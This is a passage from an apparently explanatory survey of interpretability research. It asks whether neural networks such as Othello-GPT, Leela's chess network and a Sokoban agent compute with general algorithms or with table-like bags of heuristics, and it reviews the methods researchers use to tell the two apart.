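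Early in the game, the first layer sometimes represented both the board and the legal moves. Since a game has only a few possible openings, the network may have memorized them. If so, it combines memorized associations with heuristics on a single task.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so the network could reuse colours it has already computed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes that attention heads do this. Many heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They typically give recent moves more weight, and they copy a square's colour more strongly from moves that flipped its disc. The result is roughly the square's colour after its last flip.

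In one game, the network's record of the disc colour on D3 was out of date after the first layer because it did not include a flip three moves earlier. Attention heads in the second layer corrected the colour. An MLP neuron in the same layer then reversed it, because the latest move had flipped the disc again.

Maar built a simplified version of the attention layers that used little more than the directions for colours and flips. It matched the real layers on the colours of 81.8% of occupied squares, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar considers it a rough approximation. If it is broadly right, the network does more than apply unrelated local rules, because heads that cover different parts of the board all use the fact that a disc has the colour of whoever last placed or flipped it.

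Maar also expected to find neurons that follow clear rules for flipping discs. Each proposed rule specified the disc at the far end of a line, the line's direction and the number of discs to flip. For each move, Maar worked out which rules applied and held every MLP neuron that matched none of them at its average activity. If the matching neurons carried out the flips, the network should still have tracked the flips. In most layers, it tracked them no better than when all the neurons were held at their averages. It did better only in later layers, where many neurons matched and so remained active.

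Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. Neurons may also follow looser rules than those Maar proposed, as neuron 421 does by ignoring the disc at the far end of the line. A network that combines many guesses from such rules and corrects them later could fail this test.

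### When the network predicts illegal moves

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves. This probability tended to increase during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. It is a stricter measure than the 0.01% error rate, which counts only cases where the top-ranked move is illegal.

Passes may cause some of the network's mistakes. The list of moves does not mark them, and heads that attend to every second move work correctly only if the players alternate. Garg found that the network's top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of all positions, but in only 98.67% of those that followed a pass.

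Cao and colleagues also studied how the network responds when the list of moves contains an illegal one. They distinguished moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate each kind from legal moves.

The researchers then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. Their detector measures how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next, and treats a move as more suspicious if the shifts are smaller after it than before it. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or about 75% with features from a sparse autoencoder. Both results are better than the 50% expected by chance, but too weak to identify individual illegal moves reliably. They also don't show that the size of the shifts influences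 the network's predictions.

The low error rates apply to a network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network trained on championship games can treat the same board as two different states.

### An accurate board from local rules

Othello-GPT has an accurate internal board and uses it to predict moves. The best current evidence suggests that it works out much of the board from many local rules, some of which are often wrong on their own. A probe would be just as accurate if the network instead simulated the game with one compact procedure, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show how the network computes the board. Finding a neuron that follows a crude rule doesn't show that the board as a whole is inaccurate.

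The internal board is a reusable intermediate quantity, which a lookup table lacks. The mechanisms that produce and read it are more like a table, because many of their parts serve only a few squares. But they grow far more slowly with board size than a table of boards would. Increasing the board from 8 squares on each side to 16 would raise the number of patterns that make a move legal from 960 to 10,576, and the number of ways to fill the board with black, white and empty squares from about 10^30 to about 10^122. An ordinary Othello program would need only a new value for the board size.

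An ordinary program updates the board after each move, applying the same flipping rule up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT cannot do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need about as many layers as there are moves in a game. At any position in the list of moves, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at that position and earlier ones. If the fifth layer completes the board after move 30, it cannot use that board when it works on the board after move 31. The network therefore has to start from unfinished boards, so it helps to have rules that are usually right and later layers that correct their mistakes.

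A shorter method may be possible within eight layers. Each layer could copy the latest colours from earlier positions, estimate which discs each move flipped, and update the board. Repeating these steps would gradually correct the errors. Several findings fit this method. The attention heads Maar describes copy colours, and the board becomes more accurate over most of the layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs have just flipped, and that removing this information for one disc changes the predicted moves. But nobody has shown that the network computes the whole board this way.

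Even a short algorithm would look like many separate rules inside a transformer. A program can use one loop to check every square in every direction, but a neuron has fixed weights, so the network needs different neurons to check the column below A4 and the column below A5. Similarly, a chip built to run all of the program's checks at once would contain many local checks, even though a few lines of code could describe them all.

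*Mathematical Informatics* would count such a chip as implementing a succinct algorithm, since it has a short and accurate description. The part of Othello-GPT that finds legal moves may come close, because many of its neurons recognize patterns that a short program could list. The part that computes colours is further from this standard, because neuron 421's rule would not appear in a correct Othello program, although it might belong to a family of approximate rules that together have a short description.

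The network's representation of the board may show a similar pattern. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, although researchers usually read the board with a separate probe for each square. One test for the rules would be to compare neurons for different parts of the board. If the neurons for A5's column apply the same rule as those for A4's, shifted by one square, a short description could cover both. If the rules differ from column to column, the network has learned something closer to a true bag of heuristics.

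## Look-ahead, path-finding and maps in trained networks

Othello-GPT only has to predict legal moves, so knowing the current board is enough. Whether a move or a route through a city is good also depends on what happens next. Chess programs usually work this out by search, trying a move, the opponent's possible replies and their own answers, then evaluating the resulting positions. A network that turns a position into a move in a single pass does no visible search. It could rely on learned judgments about which moves look promising, or work out some of the consequences internally.

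### Grandmaster-level chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

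The network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also completely solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorized positions cannot explain the result.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network approximates Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But they did not look inside it, and a large bag of heuristics could also work on new positions. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen. Extra layers would help with step-by-step calculation but would also allow more elaborate heuristics.

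When the network is winning easily, it gives several moves nearly the same top score, so it may switch between winning plans and complete none of them. A player following a plan would not have this weakness. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside the network used by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with search. They studied the network alone, without search. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the square where the piece lands.

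"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chose the knight move based only on the current position, its internal activity at h4 should not matter much to that choice.

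To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board that affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activity from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activity at the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right first move as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. No other square had an average effect larger than the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 37%, except the changed square and the first move's landing square.

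Two kinds of attention head help explain this. One head in layer 12 carries information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing this link had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, which could help determine what a piece can do once it has moved. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, blocking information from the second move's landing square in the heads for that piece had an equally large effect. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

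This is good evidence that the network uses future moves, but only in a selected group of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

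In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that a chess network considers more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, disrupting a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line. Cruz also found traces of the player's third move in the network, and weak traces of the fourth.

The mechanism seems specialized, however. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves to a different square. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. But the layer 12 head responds to the capture pattern whether it occurs at the start of a line or several moves later. The mechanism is therefore more reusable than a rule for one kind of position, but less general than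 a search procedure that handles every sequence of moves the same way. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the full network chose a different one. Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The player's second move could still be read from the network, and removing the link in the layer-12 head still made the right first move less likely.

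The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When the researchers shifted the activity of one late layer against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set, the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change probably did more than uncover answers the network had already found.

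Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and on these puzzles that search would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective does not explain the mistakes. The researchers think that a preference for safety is sensible in most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong. This heuristic overrides look-ahead in Leela, much as stored labels overrode a general method in the image classifier that memorized random labels. Finding an algorithm in a network is therefore not enough to predict the network's output.

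### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers understand planning in more detail in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in component for predicting the results of actions. The network's memory has a position for each square of the board, and the network updates this memory three times before every move.

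For each square, the researchers trained a probe to read whether the network would next push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at once, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

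The researchers then edited the plans in 400 levels that had both a short and a long route. Half the levels tested the player's path and half tested a box's path. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. With edits in the third layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

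Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method from the weights of a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In a "push right" channel, a high number means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. The network builds its plan in four steps:

1. **Start.** Boxes and targets activate the channels on nearby squares.
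2. **Extend.** A small set of weights copies activity from each square to the next one along the route. If "push right" is active on one square, it becomes active on the square to its right. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets or around corners.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
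4. **Choose.** If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the weights responsible in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, not because any channel measures length. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

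This is much closer to a general algorithm than to a table of memorized levels. The same weights extend a route anywhere on the board, and the partial routes are reusable intermediate results. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. Its design helps explain this. The network applies the same weights to every square and repeats its layers, which gives it the loop that Othello-GPT lacks, though it still had to learn what to do in each pass.

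### A shortest-path method in ten connections

The Bellman-Ford method finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point on a map. It first gives the start a distance of 0 and every other point a very large one. In each round, it then updates every point by adding each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting link and keeping the smallest total.

For example, suppose direct roads run from the start to A (2 km), from the start to B (7 km) and from A to B (3 km). After the first round, A's distance is 2 km and B's is 7 km. After the second, B's distance is 5 km, because the route through A is shorter (2 + 3 = 5).

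He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, looked for this method in a graph neural network, which keeps a set of numbers for each point on a map and updates them using the numbers of neighbouring points. The network had two layers, enough for two rounds. The researchers trained it on a few maps with at most six points, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. It worked on maps of up to 200 points.

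A circuit of ten connections, out of 18,240, matched the smallest circuit that theory allows for this method. On its own, the circuit was slightly more accurate than the whole network, with an error score of 0.0545 compared with 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error score rose to about 21,871.

The network's design already took the smallest value over a point's neighbours, so training mainly had to find the right sum to feed into that step. The whole network worked well on new maps after about 1,000 epochs, but the ten connections did not work alone until about 3,000. Before that, the network used a larger circuit for the same job, and the penalty gradually removed the excess. In modular addition, by contrast, cleanup removed memorized answers.

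He and colleagues also trained a network on a second task at the same time, determining whether a point can be reached from the start in two steps. The standard method, breadth-first search, marks the start's neighbours, then their neighbours. The network instead used a simpler rule, multiplying its internal value for the shortest distance by −0.29 and adding 2.65. Small distances gave a positive result, meaning "reachable". Points out of reach kept the very large distance they were initially assigned, which gave a negative result.

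This shortcut scored 100% on the test maps, so no one could have detected it from the answers. It should fail on a map where a point is two steps away but the links are long enough to push the result below zero. A network can therefore use a general algorithm for one task and a rule of thumb based on that algorithm's output for another.

A suitable design does not guarantee success either. A third network was trained on seven map tasks. Its accuracy on new maps was 98% for breadth-first search but only 36% for depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back.

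### Testing a map with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that common tests can make a network's internal map look better than it is. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that always lists all seven columns as legal is right in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

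They propose a stricter test. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same routes available, however they got there. A network fails if it accepts a continuation after one history but rejects it after the other. A companion test checks whether the network can tell different states apart.

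The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, as traffic might cause, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three nearly always gave a legal next turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the best route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints.

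To test the networks further, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The destination always remained reachable.

| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Passes the same-state test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
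| With a 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| With a 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The first two networks failed after a few unexpected turns, even though a probe could read their location. They had evidently learned to produce good routes without a map they could use from anywhere. The network trained on random walks coped well with detours, but it still failed half of the same-state pairs. When the researchers reconstructed a map from its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a much more accurate map, so random errors alone did not explain the network's mistakes.

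The companion test is harder to interpret for the first two networks because it counts every legal route as a valid continuation, while a network trained on shortest routes should give roundabout ones almost no probability. This mismatch can't easily explain the failures on same-state pairs, since the best route from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

The two Othello networks from Li and colleagues' study differed in a similar way. The one trained on random games passed both tests and nearly always played legal games after detours. The one trained on championship games failed on most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and broke down as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Cao and colleagues suggest that the championship network probably memorized statistics of move sequences. Both networks had scored similarly on the existing tests, which check the top-ranked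 move and probe for the board state.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict accurately without using the method researchers expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that learned to predict the paths of planets very well. They then tested what it had learned by giving it a little information about a new task and seeing how it extrapolated. If it used Newtonian mechanics, its predictions of the forces on planets should follow Newton's law, under which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Instead, the formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense.

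*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. It contrasts Kepler's description of the shapes of orbits with Newton's explanation of them through forces. A network that fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions could predict the next one without representing any force. This method would be compact and would work for new orbits. A network that lacks Newton's law may therefore be using such a method rather than looking up its answers, but it may be little help with questions about forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that networks that did better on such tests also did better when trained further on tasks that depend on the same underlying model.

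### Which training goes with which result

The clearest pattern is that what a network learns depends on how varied its training data is. In random Othello games and random walks, almost any legal move can come next, so a network can predict reliably only from the current state. Championship games and shortest routes follow regular patterns, which a network can learn to continue without knowing which other moves are possible.

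The amount of data may also matter. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 91 million routes, while the network for ordinary shortest routes had 89 million parameters and trained on 2.9 million routes. But the network for varied shortest routes, which was as large as the random-walk one and trained on 31 million routes, handled detours no better than the smaller network, so more data of the same kind was not enough. The Othello comparison is less certain, because there are far fewer championship games than games a computer can generate.

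The Sokoban and shortest-path networks also had the advantage of designs that repeat similar operations and apply the same weights at every location. Sokoban players do badly if they ignore later consequences, and the shortest-path network was trained on carefully chosen maps with a penalty on unnecessary weights. Leela's network had neither shared weights across its layers nor such a penalty, but it learned from the results of search, which favor moves that work out well several turns later.

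These networks differ in too many ways to tell which condition matters most. Training two copies of one Othello design, one on random games and the other on an equal number of championship games, would separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount. Training Leela's design on human moves instead of search results would show whether look-ahead depends on learning from search.

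## How to tell a stored table from an algorithm inside a network

A network can play legal moves, find routes or predict orbits without using the method that researchers expect, so good performance doesn't settle whether it uses a table or an algorithm. Researchers can instead test for the four marks of a table-like mechanism, but every test has a weakness:

| Mark of a table | Test | Main weakness |
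|---|---|---|
| Its parts grow in number with the cases | Train networks on larger versions of a task and count their working parts | The count depends on what one treats as a part |
| Each part serves one case or a few | Remove parts and count the cases that go wrong | Other parts can make up for the loss |
| It has no reusable intermediate quantities | Change a suspected quantity and see whether later results change to match | A flexible enough search can find the quantity in almost any network |
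| It fails outside the stored cases | Hold some cases out of training | A bag of heuristics can pass, and a complete table always does |

Researchers also need to ablate a representative sample of parts. Even a table has some shared parts, such as whatever passes the chosen entry to the output, and removing one of those would ruin every answer. Researchers therefore can't rely on the single most damaging ablation to rule out a table. The evidence for a table is that most of its parts each serve only a few cases.

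A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of predicting an Othello board while ignoring flipped discs. Garg recommends also comparing it with the best prediction possible from the full input. Held-out tests are more informative when they include cases where shortcuts should fail, as in the test that used different taxi routes to the same corner.

### Proving accuracy without checking every case

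To guarantee that a table of 12,769 sums is correct, someone has to check every entry, because any of them could be wrong. If they can guarantee a network's accuracy with much less work than running it on every input, the network must have structure that a bare table lacks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

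Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but a proof can be much shorter than a check of every one because the head's output is a weighted average. If the network correctly answers 50 for both (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7), it must also do so for (50, 12, 31, 7), where the lead of 50 over any wrong answer is a weighted average of its leads in the other two cases. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order. It then only has to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value.

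| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention rises with a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input and still guarantees most of the network's accuracy. The guarantees get weaker because a proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity.

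Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained, meaning that researchers can get them only by observing the network. The proof that runs every input treats the network as a lookup table and leaves about a billion, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. The 34-million-step proof leaves about 16,000.

These networks are too small to store a complete table of the answers. Judging by the size of their matrices, they have about 8,300 weights, while the table would take about 100 million bits. Compact proofs are more useful for networks large enough to store one, such as the modular-addition networks.

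Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to networks that add modulo 59 using the Pizza method. These networks must double the angle of the midpoint between two numbers. Earlier researchers had confirmed that the MLP layer does this by running it on every pair, which Yip and colleagues count as no understanding of how it works. They found that its neurons approximate the area under a curve:

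$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under this curve. The neuron's shift φ gives the rectangle's position, and the shift in its output weights is almost exactly 2φ, as the formula requires. The neurons' shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles cover the whole range. Their total is the familiar score for candidate *c*, apart from the factor that depends on the distance between *a* and *b*.

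Running the MLP, which has 512 neurons and works on vectors of 128 numbers, on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million operations. A proof that grows only in proportion to the combined number of weights and pairs takes about 69,000. For the main network's four frequencies, this kind of proof bounded the neurons' error at 48% to 70% of the exact result, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Across other networks where the approximation was good, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The explanation therefore captures real structure, but it doesn't yet account for most of the neurons' precision, partly because errors in neighbouring rectangles partially cancel and the researchers have no computationally efficient way to calculate by how much.

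The search for a complete explanation also revealed a mechanism that earlier work had missed. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula unexpectedly explained 98%, even though this was a Pizza network. The neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest.

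A failure to find a compact proof is weak evidence for a table. Gross and colleagues simplified several of their network's matrices, each with only a small error. They didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case, which made the guarantee useless even though the actual combined error was small. This problem is likely to get worse in networks with more layers. So far, the method has worked only on small networks with simple tasks.

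### One network, many explanations

A compact proof starts from an explanation, and several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

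XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The second formula lists the two cases where the answer is 1, so it is a small lookup table. Even for a function this simple, explanations can differ in whether they describe a table.

The researchers first looked for parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85 such circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values when the researchers swapped activity between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

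As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests can rule out a wrong explanation. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They discuss whether this matters, since several explanations can be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. Researchers can decide whether a mechanism is table-like without settling on a single explanation, as long as the remaining explanations agree on the four marks. Many of the differences between circuits may not affect those marks.

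*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem with tests for intermediate quantities. These tests map a network's activations to the values of an algorithm's variables. Researchers swap one of these values between two runs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

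Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that activity in every layer can lead to every possible output. Since each layer's activations determine the whole input, the mapping itself can compute the algorithm's intermediate value. When researchers swap that value, the mapping can select activations that lead to the required output.

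The table for addition modulo 113 shows why this is a problem. A mapping could group the table's 12,769 entries by their totals before any subtraction of 113. Changing the total from 126 to 91 would then mean switching to an entry whose total is 91, and the table would output 91. The table would pass as a network that adds, even though the totals came from the mapping, which lists one for every entry.

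The problem also arises in practice. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights.

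### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only simple mappings, and most researchers use linear ones. When Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training, linear mappings became more successful roughly as the model became more accurate, while the most flexible mappings were nearly perfect throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. The Othello board seemed to be stored non-linearly until researchers coded the pieces as "mine" and "yours".

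Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer linear mappings, which sometimes did better than the network itself. Allowing only linear mappings would also not rule out the addition table. If the table has one neuron per pair of numbers, a linear mapping can give each neuron a separate weight and so list all the totals.

Testing the mapping on new inputs is a better safeguard here. A mapping fitted to half of the table's entries would have no information about the totals in the other half, but in a network that adds, the same mapping should work for both halves. The flexible mappings for the sentences about Juana and Kristi worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new, so they had probably learned facts about particular names.

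In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare families of networks without choosing one explanation. They start with two networks and make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then compare the variants' internal activity to score how similar the two families are. The score is near 1 if the families are too similar to tell apart and near 0 if each network consistently resembles its own variants more than the other network.

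They tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and the other two use counting to detect duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting networks and counting networks averaged 0.01. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

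This method shows whether two networks work alike, but it doesn't show how either works. Researchers could use it to compare an unexplained network with one built as a table and another built to use an algorithm. But for trained models, the variants depend on knowing which parts belong to the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that there may be many candidate circuits.

How quickly a network learns a new function can also be evidence of the method it already uses. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained 100 networks to turn *x* into 2*x* + 2. A network could double *x* and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result. Both methods give the same outputs, but they are not equally easy to adapt to a new function. Changing the doubling step to multiply by 4 gives 4*x* + 2 in the first method and 4(*x* + 1),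 or 4*x* + 4, in the second.

The researchers therefore measured which of these new functions each network learned faster, and repeated the test with five other pairs of functions. In at least five of the six tests, 54 networks behaved as if they added first and 13 as if they doubled first. The remaining 33 were too inconsistent to classify. By chance, only about 22 of the 100 networks would have been consistent enough to classify. Standard comparisons of activations and weights could not reliably separate the two groups.

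However, learning speed depends on the learning rule as well as the mechanism. Morrison and colleagues built a tiny network that plainly doubles *x* and then adds 2. With ordinary training, it learned 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, as expected. With a rule that also pulled its weights towards each other, it learned 4*x* + 4 faster. They consider defining a network's algorithm by what it learns easily, even when its parts suggest another one. The parts seem more relevant to whether a network looks up its current answers.

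A similar test could still help detect tables. Researchers could retrain a modular-addition network on a few pairs with every answer raised by 1. A network that uses trigonometry could adapt by rotating the angles it compares with the sum, which would also change its answers to the other pairs. A table would have to change each entry separately, so retraining on a few pairs would not help with the rest.

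### Whether one neuron has one job

The catalogues of arithmetic and Othello rules treat each neuron as a separate part with its own function. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units of analysis, because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Suppose a network has 100 features that each serve 10 cases, and each neuron combines five features. Ablating a feature would damage 10 cases, while ablating a neuron would damage up to 50. The same network would therefore look much less like a table to someone who studied neurons than to someone who studied features. Compact proofs partly avoid this problem because they measure the total work needed to guarantee the network's answers, whichever units the explanation uses.

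Recent work is more favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits described in terms of neurons are as sparse as those described in terms of sparse autoencoder features. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a suggestion by Cammarata (2026) that networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers originally thought.

Even if most neurons in a network each have one main job, the network need not be a bag of heuristics. In the modular-addition network, most neurons each compute with waves of a single frequency, and together they carry out a general algorithm. To tell a bag of heuristics from a general algorithm, researchers have to know how the neurons' computations combine.

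### The same picture from different interiors

Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training often produces badly organized networks, even when their outputs are excellent. The main example, as Sheppard and colleagues describe it, is a network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Researchers can also display the activity of any unit in such a network as a picture, which shows how the unit responds to every possible input.

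Visitors had bred a network to draw a butterfly, and its units showed simple, mostly symmetric patterns that matched the butterfly's structure. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same butterfly. Its output looked nearly identical, but its units showed irregular, asymmetric patterns. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because related things, such as the two wings, have separate representations, and entangled because unrelated things share a representation.

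Fracture makes a network more like a table. If a network that draws a butterfly represents distance from the midline, it can use the same parts to draw both wings. A network without such a shared quantity has to learn the left and right wings separately, just as a table stores 55 + 71 and 71 + 55 as separate entries. Testing the outputs could not reveal this difference, because both networks draw almost every pixel the same.

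It is less clear how common the problem is. The two butterfly networks are tiny, and they differ in how they were made as well as in how they are organized. People bred one over many generations, while the other was trained only to copy the finished picture. Gradient descent can also produce very regular networks, as it does in modular addition.

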